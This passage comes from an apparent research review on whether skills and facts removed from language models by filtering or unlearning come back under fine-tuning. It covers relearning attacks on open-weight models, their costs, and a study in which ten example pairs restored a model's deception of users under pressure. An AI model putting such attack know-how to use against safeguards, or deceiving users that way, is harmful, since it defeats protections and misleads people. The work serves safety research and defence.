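Each further unit below zero reduces the training needed to acquire the skill by a factor of a little over nine. The fit used no data on capitals, so we can use it to test whether learning capitals takes as much training as learning a skill would at the same distance.

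| Checkpoint and model | Distance | Cost from the line | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 billion tokens, first | −0.454 | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| 2.15 billion tokens, second | −0.561 | 8.4% | 12.3% |
| 3.36 billion tokens, first | −0.962 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 3.36 billion tokens, second | −0.917 | 3.8% | 1.1% |

Knowledge of the capitals did not return consistently faster or slower than the line for skills. This is the study's best evidence comparing skills with facts, and it suggests that a model's readiness matters more than which of the two is missing.

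The match is loose, though. In the smaller models, the fine-tuning needed to restore a skill at a given distance fell by almost half with each tenfold increase in model size. If that continued up to seven billion weights, restoring a skill would take less fine-tuning than the line indicates, and at least the two figures for capitals in the top rows would look high.

The required scores also differ greatly. For agreement, the model chooses between two forms, so guessing scores 0.50 and the required 0.85 is good performance. Guessing among 102 capitals scores about 0.01. The required 0.20 is well above that, but it still means the model gives the right capital only a fifth of the probability. Even the fully trained models reached only 0.33 and 0.39 on capitals. Relearning capitals would have taken more fine-tuning if the required score had been 0.30, and relearning agreement would have taken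 less if its required score had been lower.

The capital scores were also noisy, so Marosi and Antal averaged five neighbouring measurements before deciding when a model had reached the level. For one checkpoint, the first single measurement above 0.20 came at 3.0%, whereas the averaged score reached the level at 11.0%. Requiring three consecutive measurements above the level changed another figure from 15.2% to 22.6%.

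Both models had also read fewer than 3.5 billion tokens by their last checkpoint, and developers train models of this size on hundreds or thousands of times as many. The figure for capitals was still falling steeply then. In a fully trained model, both figures might be so low that the difference no longer mattered.

### Rust: counting what the model had read before

Marosi and Antal also removed whole documents, as a developer might before releasing a model. They trained a seven-billion-weight model on text in which the programming language Rust was filtered down to 3% of its usual share, then continued training on the unfiltered text. At places in Rust files that require some knowledge of the language, the filtered model predicted the next token correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model.

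The model closed half of this gap after training on 9.4 million tokens of ordinary text, 2.1% of the 450 million that an unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Only about 0.222% of the text is Rust, so this training included roughly 21,000 tokens of Rust, perhaps 2,000 lines of code.

That figure overstates how quickly the model learned Rust, because the filter had missed some of it. The model had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust, more than 12 times as many as it read while closing half of the gap. The next table includes both token counts.

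| Share of the gap closed | Rust tokens after the return | All Rust tokens | Unfiltered model's Rust tokens at the same accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 21,000 | 280,000 | 1.0 million | 28% |
| Three quarters | 89,000 | 348,000 | 2.7 million | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 757,000 | 1.0 million | 5.7 million | 18% |

The filtered model still needed much less Rust in total, presumably because much of what it had learned from other programming languages also applies to Rust. But the reduction is about fourfold at the halfway point, much smaller than the nearly fiftyfold reduction that the 2.1% suggests.

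Training on some Rust before the return probably helps more than expected from the amount. In small chess models, keeping 3% of the replies to check cut the training needed after the return to a quarter of that needed when none were kept.

The model's ability to write Rust code improved much later than its ability to predict it. Marosi and Antal gave the model 212 programming tasks, sampled ten answers to each, and checked how many compiled, meaning they passed the basic checks needed to turn code into a program.

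| Tokens of text after the return | Answers that compiled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% |
| 7.9 million | 19.8% |
| 31.5 million | 16.3% |
| 126 million | 20.0% |
| 252 million | 28.5% |
| 500 million | 37.4% |

The unfiltered model's compile rate was 44.7% at the start of this period and 41.1% at the end. The filtered model's compile rate hardly changed up to 126 million tokens, although by then the model had closed more than three quarters of the gap in prediction. The share of answers that ran correctly stayed low, rising from 3.8% to 6.3% in the filtered model and ending at 7.6% in the unfiltered one.

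A single badly wrong token stops a Rust function from compiling, so the share of functions that compile can stay flat while the model's token predictions steadily improve. The same skill can therefore seem to return quickly or slowly, depending on whether the test measures token predictions or complete programs. Many tests of facts require only one short answer, which makes them more like the token-prediction test. Comparing them with a test of complete programs would make facts seem to return faster than skills, even if the model had relearned both equally well.

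### Astronomy, Rust and Chinese in smaller models

Marosi and Antal also removed astronomy, Rust and Chinese from models with 20 to 300 million weights. This time they removed every document that their labels identified, whereas the large Rust model had read a fraction of those documents. They continued each model on unfiltered text for 300 steps, or about 79 million tokens. The table gives the number of domain tokens each model needed to close half of its accuracy gap, as a share of the number an unfiltered model needed to reach the same accuracy.

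| Model size | Astronomy | Rust | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 3.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 60 million | 7.5% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 150 million | 3.7% | 6.6% | 6.1% |
| 300 million | 1.9% | 4.8% | More than 5.9% |

Astronomy returned before Rust in three of the four model sizes, as expected if facts return faster than skills. However, the margin was small in one of those three, and the astronomy results themselves vary fourfold. Each combination of subject and model size was run only once. After adjusting for complexity, a statistical model that assumed the same amount of fine-tuning would restore all three subjects explained the results better than one that let the amount differ by subject.

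The subjects also don't divide neatly into skills and facts. Astronomy contains many facts, but the test measured how well the model predicted specialised words in new documents, which a model can often do from the surrounding explanation. Chinese requires both grammar and a large vocabulary.

These runs were all too short to show how the recovery ends. Only the smallest Chinese model closed three quarters of its gap, at a cost of 8.3%. The others had closed between 42% and 67% of theirs by the end.

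### Skills the model once had

For chess, Marosi and Antal took models that had learned to reply to check, removed the skill, and compared them with models that had never trained on such replies. They removed it by withdrawal (continuing to train without the targets), gradient ascent, or a method like RMU.

The two groups had the same starting weights and almost the same amount of training. This makes the comparison cleaner than Lee and colleagues' oracle matching, where the student that once had the skill had also trained longer.

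Removal often left some of the skill in place, which would give those models a head start. Marosi and Antal therefore began counting tokens for the never-trained model only when it reached the score at which the model with the skill removed had started. From there, the never-trained model still needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target level. Models that had once learned the skill therefore kept something useful in their weights that the score did not measure.

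Models never trained to close rings in molecules needed about 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had once had it needed to recover it. The ratio is approximate because recovery took one to three steps.

For agreement, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so the never-trained model was sometimes faster. The methods had not fully removed agreement. Scores fell to between 0.61 and 0.74, while never-trained models scored about 0.50, the same as guessing. Five of the unlearned models had already returned to the required 0.85 before the targets came back, which left only seven comparisons. The never-trained models also learned agreement with at most 2.6% of the tokens a new model needs, so previous knowledge of agreement could save few more tokens.

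A capable model learns agreement quickly whether or not it has learned it before, which affects how we should read the agreement results in the large models. If someone removed agreement from a released model and the skill returned within ten steps, the speed alone would be little evidence that the skill had survived.

The chess skill returned especially quickly after gradient ascent. Marosi and Antal resumed ordinary training, still leaving out the replies to check. Within 12 steps, the models put 81 to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies rather than on moves that left the king in danger. The same training changed that share by less than three percentage points in the never-trained models.

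Mathematics returned similarly in Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B model, but much of that recovery could have come from repairing general damage to the model. General damage is a much less likely explanation for the chess results, because Marosi and Antal kept only unlearned models whose background loss had risen by at most 0.05. The chess skill must have stayed in the weights, and something fairly weak must have suppressed it.

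The rebound doesn't always happen. After the RMU-like method suppressed ring closing in the molecule models, 240 more training steps without the targets left the score at 0.09 or lower. The skill was still easy to restore, but only by training on at least some examples of it.

Results on medical text are consistent with the chess ratios. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) needed about three times as many tokens to teach medicine to a model that had read medical text without being trained to predict it as to restore medical knowledge after RMU. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also report that filtering resists fine-tuning better than later unlearning does.

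Marosi and Antal did not apply any of the removal methods to capitals. Their study therefore compares a withheld skill with withheld facts, and withheld skills with unlearned ones, but not an unlearned skill with unlearned facts. That last comparison looks feasible, because they already had two large models trained on capitals throughout. They could have unlearned the capitals from those models and compared the fine-tuning needed to recover them with the amounts measured in the study.

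### When disuse lasts much longer

An unlearned skill may not keep its advantage forever. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using a transformer with about 12.6 million weights trained on strings from a four-level artificial grammar. At each level, any symbol could expand into six different pairs of symbols, chosen at random. They then fine-tuned the model on strings that used only three of the six, without penalising it for using the others.

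Applying such a grammar is a skill, since the model has to combine rules in strings it has never seen. But the pairings of symbols with expansions are arbitrary, so each rule on its own is more like a fact. A model that knows five expansions of a symbol can infer very little about the sixth.

The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules almost entirely. It could still interpret them when they appeared earlier in a string, and it represented them internally in nearly the same way as the rules it still used. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. A higher learning rate sped up both changes. The time until the model stopped producing the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until the representations faded was inversely proportional to its square.

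Luo and colleagues then trained the model on the full grammar again, starting from different points in this process. They counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in its output, close to the normal 50%. A model retrained soon after it had stopped using the deleted rules relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a new model learned them. The advantage was largest at the highest level.

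The lowest level was an exception at every starting point. The fine-tuned model took longer than a new model to learn those simple pairings, because a new model learns them within very few steps and the fine-tuned model first had to undo its suppression of them. Its slower relearning does not show that the knowledge was lost, since the early checkpoints could still interpret the rules.

The advantage at the other levels shrank as the restricted fine-tuning went on. It started to shrink while the representations were still intact, apparently because the model kept making the deleted rules less likely. From the latest starting point, when the representations had also faded, the model relearned the top level faster than a new model did but took longer at the other three. These relearning times come from a single run.

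## Whether skills are stored more redundantly than facts

A removed skill may return quickly because the model stored it in several places, and removing it from one left it in the others. This would make skills return faster than facts only if skills were stored in more places than facts. A fast return can also have other causes.

### Four explanations for a fast return

Suppose a developer removes a model's ability to multiply, and a short fine-tune restores it. The model may have had spare copies of the procedure that the developer missed. It may have had only one copy, which the removal left intact but stopped from affecting the output. The model may be able to do most of multiplication using addition, which the developer left alone, so it has little to learn. Or multiplication may be such a short rule that almost any model could learn it from a few examples. More than one of these explanations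 can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction for a skill | Prediction for isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | The skill survives or returns fast until every copy has gone | The same, if facts have copies too |
| Blocked function | Training on one part of the skill, or on other text, restores the rest | Training on some facts restores others |
| Related abilities | A capable model learns it fast even if it never had it | Little or no help |
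| Short rule | Even a new model needs few examples | Each fact needs its own example |

Strictly speaking, a skill is stored redundantly only if the model has spare copies of it. Related abilities and short rules would make skills return faster than facts even if the developer had deleted the skills completely.

Spare copies are also a limited explanation for recovery. A working copy should keep the score high immediately after the damage, before any retraining. Lo and colleagues' pruned DistilBERT lost almost all of its labelling skill, so no remaining copy was working. The location concept later reappeared in the middle layers. Retraining may have built it there from scratch, or it may have made a small adjustment to a dormant copy.

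### Facts have backups too

The best-known evidence of backups comes from tests of factual recall. A language model adds up the contributions of all its layers to give each possible next token a score, called a logit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how much each layer contributed to the logit of the model's answer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the other layers' contributions again. They used a seven-billion-weight model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

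When researchers disabled an attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Some feed-forward layers near the end, which normally lower the leading answer's score (its logit), also lowered it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. In a hypothetical case where a middle layer added 2.0 to the answer's logit, disabling it would lower the total by only about 0.6. The compensation happened immediately, without retraining.

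Earlier researchers had suspected that backups come from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training. McGrath and colleagues found backups in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as the only cause.

It is less clear what the later layer duplicates. Recalling a fact requires a stored association and a procedure for looking it up, and attention layers may mostly perform the lookup. If so, the backup could be a second copy of a general lookup skill rather than of the fact about Wagner. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers and did not settle whether the same backup is used for different facts.

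*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) gives more direct evidence that models store single facts more than once. It describes groups of neurons that hold the same fact, such as that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania. The model needs only one neuron in the group to be active to recall the fact. Each neuron may also help to store other facts, so deleting one could leave the model able to name Dodoma but damage its recall of something else.

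Skills have backups as well. In the standard example, the model must complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the name that occurs only once. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, researchers have identified three attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that are mainly responsible for choosing the name, and eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups by comparing each head before and after removing the main three. Its ranking of the candidate heads scored 0.941, where 1 would put all eight backups at the top and 0.5 is chance. Three methods that examined only the intact model scored between 0.58 and 0.65.

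Backup heads are therefore hard to detect until the main heads are removed, which supports Pochinkov and Schoots's choice to recalculate their neuron scores after each pruning round.

Finding eight backup heads for the names task and a few neurons for the Dodoma fact doesn't show that the skill has more copies than the fact. Heads and neurons are very different units, and the researchers looked for backups in different ways.

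### Some of the repair involves no copies

A model can compensate for a removed component without having a second one that does the same job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on the full range of training text rather than one task. They found compensation throughout, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect.

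Part of the recovery came from normalisation, a final step that rescales the model's combined signal to a standard size. Removing a head can shrink the signal, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. This raises the answer's score even if the model has no copy of the removed head.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions the idea of backups more broadly. It argues that some heads already counteract others in the intact model, and that removing a head merely ends the opposition to it. As an invented example, suppose one head adds 3 to the logit of the correct name and another, responding to it, subtracts 1, for a net contribution of 2. If removing the first head stops the second from subtracting, the logit falls by 2 rather than 3, although nothing has taken over the first head's job. In the names task, seven heads fitted the pattern that the paper predicts, and all seven counteracted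 other heads in this way.

That result covers one task, and it can't explain the neurons that can each produce "Dodoma" on their own. But it does mean that the 70% in the Chinchilla model doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge is duplicated, because part of that figure came from late layers that stopped suppressing the answer.

### Pruning harms facts before some skills

If skills had more copies than facts, damage spread over the whole network should harm facts first. Jin, Clement and colleagues found this pattern in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). They pruned open-weight models with SparseGPT, which deletes weights while keeping each layer's output as close as possible to the original on a small sample of text. They then compared how well the models answered questions from memory with how well they did tasks whose prompts contained all the necessary information.

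The next table shows how much they could prune before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value, averaged over four models with 13 to 33 billion weights.

| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions from memory | 30% |
| Web search questions from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions with a helpful passage | 50% |
| Google search questions with a helpful passage | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the true answer | 70% |
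| Learning a linear rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a small neural network's rule from 32 examples | 60% |
| Learning a decision tree from 32 examples | 70% |

In the last three tasks, each example paired four whole numbers with a label set by a randomly chosen rule, and the model had to work out the label for four new numbers. No training text could have contained the answer, so this is a fairly pure test of skill. Heavy pruning still did little extra harm when Jin and colleagues added more numbers to each example, until the linear task was almost impossible, so the skill did not survive simply because the task was easy.

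Jin and colleagues suggest that skills may survive because they take up little room. This is a simpler explanation than spare copies, which would also explain these results. Every independent fact needs some storage, so the number of weights must grow with the number of facts. Learning from examples in the prompt may need only one small set of weights, which the model can reuse for any rule.

Models that were small from the start support this reading. Meta trained its OPT models of different sizes on the same amount of text. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion reduced accuracy on questions answered from memory by more than 5%, while going all the way to 6.7 billion reduced accuracy on questions with a helpful passage by no more than 5%. The smaller models show the same pattern even though no copies were removed from them. The larger models may still have extra copies, but the result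 can be explained without them.

The pruning method also matters here. SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's outputs on ordinary text. A skill the model uses on almost every page affects those outputs far more than a rarely used fact, such as the capital of Tanzania, so the method probably protects widely used skills. Someone who wanted to remove a skill would instead look for the weights it depends on. A compact skill could therefore survive general pruning and still be easy to delete deliberately.

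Facts and skills also depend on different parts of the network. In one of the models, LLaMA-13B, pruning 60% of the feed-forward weights reduced accuracy on the trivia questions by 14% more than pruning 60% of the attention weights did. Both kinds of layer mattered about equally for learning a linear rule. This fits the suspicion that the backup attention layers in the Chinchilla model duplicated the look-up procedure rather than the facts.

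More recent work shows that some skills hold up poorly under pruning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. When pruned models were given the original model's successful reasoning, they still assigned the end-of-reasoning marker a much higher probability at the right place than earlier. But when they wrote their own reasoning, they fell into loops and often never reached the point where it should end.

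*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports the same failure in Ornith-1.5-122B, a model that divides part of each layer into 256 subnetworks called experts. Earlier work had found that models can lose half their experts and still write code almost as well as before. With only 64 experts left in each layer, Ornith repeated itself while reasoning about programming problems until it ran out of tokens.

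A little retraining that stopped the loops could sharply raise the coding score without restoring any coding skill, as with other general damage. Neither paper compares this with the loss of facts.

### Arithmetic breaks like a store of facts

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged a model more selectively. They measured the curvature of its prediction error, which is how much the error rises when the weights move slightly in a given direction, and averaged it over about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. The average is high for directions that affect predictions on many texts and low for those that matter for only a few.

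Calculating this exactly would take far too much computing power for a large model, so they used an approximation. For each weight matrix, it finds the main patterns *i* in the training signals that come back from the output and the main patterns *j* in the activations that go in. Each pair of patterns corresponds to one direction in the weights:

*curvature of the pair = strength of signal pattern i × strength of activation pattern j*

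They ranked the pairs and kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature. They deleted the rest from two of the feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open-weight model. They did not use a forget set, which is a set of examples of what to remove.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied passage | 93–99% |
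| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Logical reasoning held up better than factual recall, as one would expect if skills use shared directions and facts use narrow ones. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for questions about the chief executives of companies but barely changed for questions about the largest city of a country.

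Mathematics is the exception among skills, because it lost more than factual recall did. The edit seems to have damaged the model's calculations rather than the reasoning around them. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20, 80 and 160, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder exam, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%.

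Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums individually, or that it may calculate them with a precise mechanism it rarely uses for other text. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, arithmetic is a poor stand-in for skills in general, yet the best-controlled relearning experiments, such as Lee and colleagues', often use it.

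The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the model stores spare copies of skills or facts. Merullo and colleagues deliberately kept the directions that many texts share, so logical reasoning may have survived because they left its only copy alone. They did not retrain the model, but they expect memorised passages would tend to resurface if someone did.

### The strongest directions return first

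*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* connects how a model represents material to how quickly the model relearns it. A model's activations on the forget set can be pictured as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cloud is long in a few directions and thin in most others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and orders them from longest to shortest. A direction's strength is the standard deviation *σ* of the points along it.

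In Llama 3.1 8B, a few strong directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Unlearning with gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining then reversed that movement, often by more than 90%. Retraining reversed much less of the movement along weak directions. NPO, RMU and other unlearning methods produced the same pattern.

The paper derives a formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses in *T* steps:

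*recovery = 1 − e^(−c × σ² × T)*

The constant *c* depends on the model and the learning rate. A single linear layer shows where the square comes from. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the activation along a direction, and the changed weights then affect the output in proportion to that same activation. The change in output is therefore proportional to the square of the activation.

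Suppose *c* × *σ*² is 0.1 for a strong direction (an invented value). Retraining reverses 90% of the change after ln(10) ÷ 0.1 steps, or about 23. For a direction with a tenth of the strength, measured as the standard deviation *σ*, *c* × *σ*² is 0.001, and the same recovery takes about 2,300 steps, a hundred times as many. In the first 23 steps, retraining reverses only 2.3% of the change in this weaker direction. A direction with a tenth of the variance, *σ*², would need only ten times as many steps as the strong one.

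Some weak directions may never recover fully, however long the attack lasts. Each training step averages over a batch of *B* examples. Let *ρ* be the share of the variation along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common. The useful signal in a step, relative to the noise, is then roughly:

*signal ÷ noise = √(B × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ))*

With 16 examples and *ρ* = 0.9, the signal is 12 times the noise. With *ρ* = 0.01, it is 0.4 times the noise, and the updates mostly cancel out. The paper argues that weak directions tend to hold details specific to one text, so training on some facts can't reconstruct the details of others.

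To test the account, the researchers excluded the 32 strongest directions for cybersecurity and the eight strongest for biology from an unlearning method, so that it acted on weaker ones. For comparison, they excluded the same number of middling or random directions. The method pushes the outputs of feed-forward layers away from their original values and filters widely shared patterns out of each weight update. The table gives accuracy on held-out WMDP questions after retraining.

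| Directions ignored during unlearning | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Strongest | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middling | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Only leaving out the strongest directions made a clear difference, which is good evidence that they matter for relearning, but they don't fully explain it. Adding the same change to plain RMU lowered cybersecurity accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Combining the filtered method with sharpness-aware minimization, which doesn't target particular directions, kept cybersecurity accuracy even lower than leaving out the strongest directions did, at 28.5%.

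The formula also assumes that the model's activations change linearly with its weights, which is reasonable only for small changes, and that retraining moves the activations back towards where they were before unlearning. It therefore describes how fast a blocked function returns, and can't be used to determine whether the function was still there after unlearning.

### Do skills lie in stronger directions?

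If skills were stored in stronger directions than facts, the formula would explain why skills return faster. A skill whose directions were three times as strong would return in a ninth of the steps. But the forget sets in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* contained only facts (Deeb and Roger's dates and filtered questions from WMDP), not skills such as coding or grammar.

The closest evidence comes from Merullo and colleagues. Their measure of curvature includes the strength of activation patterns, and the appendix to the relearning paper uses the same approximation to argue that retraining reverses changes fastest along directions of high curvature. Together, the two papers suggest that logical reasoning should return faster than isolated facts. Merullo and colleagues mention the link between curvature and ease of fine-tuning as a question for future work.

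However, Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on general text, while the relearning formula uses the strength of directions within the forget set. A direction that hardly matters in general text could be one of the strongest in a collection of sentences about historical dates. Dates do return readily. After RMU and retraining, accuracy on held-out dates was 64.3%, close to the original 68.4%.

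Arithmetic also fits the combined argument poorly. It seems to rely on directions that few texts use, so under that argument it should return slowly, yet all of Lee and colleagues' unlearned arithmetic models relearned it quickly. This is weak counter-evidence because those models were much smaller and their task was narrower. But neither paper has shown that skills in general lie in stronger directions than facts.

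### Separating copies from blocked functions

Existing experiments distinguish between some of the four explanations. Neither short rules nor related abilities can explain the return of Deeb and Roger's held-out dates, so something about those dates must have stayed in the weights. The same is true of the chess skill that returned without any practice at answering checks. Marosi and Antal's experiment with scrambled moves distinguishes related abilities from short rules, because only the advanced models learned the real moves more easily than the scrambled ones.

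None of this distinguishes a blocked function from a spare copy, because both leave something usable in the weights. Checking which components a model uses after relearning could tell them apart. An invented language would allow a fair comparison between skills and facts, because the questions and answers would look the same for both. Most of its nouns could form their plurals by a rule, which is a skill, while the rest could have irregular plurals that the model must memorise one by one, like facts.

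1. Train a small model on text in this language, and a second model on similar text without any plurals, as a never-trained baseline.
2. In a copy of the first model, find the components that produce regular plurals and remove them. Find whatever takes over, remove that too, and continue until the score matches the baseline's. Do the same for irregular plurals in another copy.
3. In fresh copies of the first model, unlearn each kind of plural. Retrain on some of the words and test on others, recording the score every few steps. Put the baseline through the same retraining.
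4. In the retrained models, remove the components that originally produced the plurals, then the backups found in step 2.

The second step would show directly whether the rule has more backups than the irregular plurals. The fourth would show what had returned. If the score collapsed when the original components were removed, the model had probably gone back to using a blocked function. If it collapsed only when the backups were removed, spare copies had taken over. If it held up after both removals, retraining had built something new, and the baseline's curve would show how much of that any similar model could have learned.

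The researchers could also measure the strength of the directions that unlearning changed for each kind of plural. If the directions for regular plurals were twice as strong, the formula predicts that retraining would reverse the changes in about a quarter as many steps.

Compensation would complicate the fourth step, since other components may take over as soon as the researchers remove the original ones. The researchers would therefore need to make the same removals in the model from before unlearning and compare the two drops. They would also need several models trained from different starting weights, because the number of backups might vary by chance between models.

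## How few examples suffice, and what that means for open-weight models

Someone who wants a removed skill back needs examples of it, a rented computer and the model's weights. They don't need to know whether retraining revives a spare copy or unblocks the original. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer keeps the weights, can monitor what users ask, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune them in private and try as many settings as they like, and the developer can't recall the copies.

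The developer of an open-weight model has to choose its safeguards before release, while an attacker can wait for better methods. Only one attacker has to succeed, because that person can publish the restored weights for anyone to download.

### What the attacker pays

To bring back a removed skill or fact, an attacker has to find suitable examples, pay for computer time, and know enough to choose workable training settings and notice when training has damaged the model.

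Compute is often the smallest part of what an attacker needs. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the longest published fine-tuning attacks, with 10,000 steps on a model with 6.9 billion weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computer time. They add that this assumes the attacker already has the data, and that some attackers can't yet fine-tune a language model.

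The data needed to restore a skill or fact can be freely available or very hard to get, depending on what the developer removed. Public code is plentiful, so anyone who wants to restore a model's coding ability can find examples. Documents about dangerous biology are harder to collect, and researchers have to apply for access to the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

Fine-tuning can sometimes restore removed knowledge even when the data is unrelated to it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal activations on harmful text, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents could bring back the removed knowledge by accident.

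### The smallest budgets

The next table collects some of the smallest amounts of retraining that brought back removed facts, skills or behaviours.

| Removed material | Retraining | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: names of ten invented authors (Yoon and colleagues) | 23 steps on other authors' names | 80% correct | Never-trained model: 0% |
| Facts: dates and exam answers from pretraining (Deeb and Roger) | 628 questions about other facts | At least 88% of the original model's accuracy | Original model after the same retraining |
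| Mostly facts: WMDP, after RMU (Ataee and Triantafillou) | 50 documents, about 60 updates | Within half a point of the original score | None |
| Skill: answering a check in chess, after gradient ascent (Marosi and Antal) | 12 steps of chess training without any replies to check | 81–91% of the relevant probability on legal replies | Never-trained models changed by less than 3 points |
| Skill: multiplication and division (Lee and colleagues) | Up to 500 steps | Quick recovery | Never-trained model: about 50% |
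| Skills and facts: code and scientific abstracts (Xu and colleagues) | A tenth of the forget set | 67.3%, originally 78.9% | None |
| Behaviour: deceiving users under pressure (Tang and Khanna) | 10 example pairs | 79% and 81% in two models, originally 71% and 63% | Original models with the same kind of training; no never-trained model |

A removed skill or fact can return even when the retraining data contains no examples of it. Those 12 steps on the chess models included no replies to check, and the retraining on author names included none of the missing names. The figures above don't show whether skills or facts need less retraining, because steps on a chess model can't be compared with documents about virology.

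The table also over-represents weak removal methods, since those take the smallest fine-tuning budgets to reverse. It leaves out failed attacks, such as Deeb and Roger's attempt to recover the invented birthdays after they were removed with gradient difference.

### Ten examples of deception

The last row comes from Tang and Khanna (2026), *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*. They studied models that answer a trivia question correctly when asked neutrally, but agree with a user's wrong answer when their standing instructions tell them to please the user. They wanted to remove the deception and leave the knowledge intact.

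They recorded how two open-weight models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, answered each question with and without the pressure. They kept the cases where the model answered truthfully without pressure but asserted the falsehood under it, then trained the model to give the true answer in both situations.

To reverse the removal, they fine-tuned the models on questions asked under pressure, each paired with a deceptive answer, making one update per pair. They also tested a hardened version of the unlearning, which simulates a 16-step attack and trains the model to remain honest after it. The table shows how often a simple text-matching program flagged answers to other questions as deceptive.

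| Pairs | QwQ, ordinary removal | QwQ, hardened | DeepSeek, ordinary removal | DeepSeek, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 71.1% | 71.1% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| 0 | 1.1% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 65.2% | 4.0% | 82.5% | 10.7% |
| 25 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 56.3% | 24.3% |

Ten pairs were enough to undo most or all of the ordinary removal. The hardened QwQ model withstood ten pairs but failed completely by 25. The hardened DeepSeek model lasted longer, but its rate was 67% after 50 pairs.

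A developer who tested the hardened QwQ model with ten pairs would have called the removal robust. The same ten pairs at three times the learning rate also defeated the removal, raising the rate of the removed behavior to 72.9%. Hardening made both models worse at following harmless instructions, and it almost eliminated QwQ's ability to keep a secret, such as a surprise party.

The way the developer packages the weights can affect the result. Tang and Khanna trained their changes as a small set of added weights, while an open release usually contains one merged set. After merging, the ordinary QwQ model also withstood ten pairs, at 2.2% and 3.3% in two attacks, but reached 88.3% after 25. Only three of the first ten pairs were about agreeing with a user's mistake, so they were a weak attack on this behaviour.

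Tang and Khanna took the pairs for these attacks from the unlearning data, which an outside attacker might not have. Ten pairs on questions the model had never unlearned worked as well or better, bringing the rates to 78.8% in QwQ and 80.6% in the DeepSeek model.

It is less clear how much of this is recovery. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same kind of training. The models then gave in to pressure on 44% and 31% of the questions where they had previously resisted it. These rates are well below those of the unlearned models, which fits the idea that some of the deceptive tendency was still in the weights. But the comparison is biased, because it tests the original models only on the questions where they were hardest to sway. A fair baseline would be a model that had never learned to please users at the expense of the truth.

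Models that researchers train to hide a skill tend to show it again after only a little fine-tuning, as one would expect when the skill was never removed.

### Why a few examples can restore a skill but not an erased fact

"Agree with the user, even when the user is wrong" is a single rule that applies to any question. The model already knew the answers, so it didn't have to learn anything about the individual questions. Each of the ten pairs required roughly the same change in behaviour, so the updates reinforced one another.

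Similarly, an example of one Python loop helps a model write other loops, and correcting "the dogs is" also helps with "the cats is". A complicated skill like chess has many parts, such as knight checks and forced blocks, and a few examples may cover only some of them.

An erased fact can't benefit from this. Suppose unlearning has truly erased *N* independent facts and the attacker supplies *m* of them. If the model learns those perfectly and guesses the rest with accuracy *g*, its overall accuracy is:

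*accuracy = (m + (N − m) × g) ÷ N*

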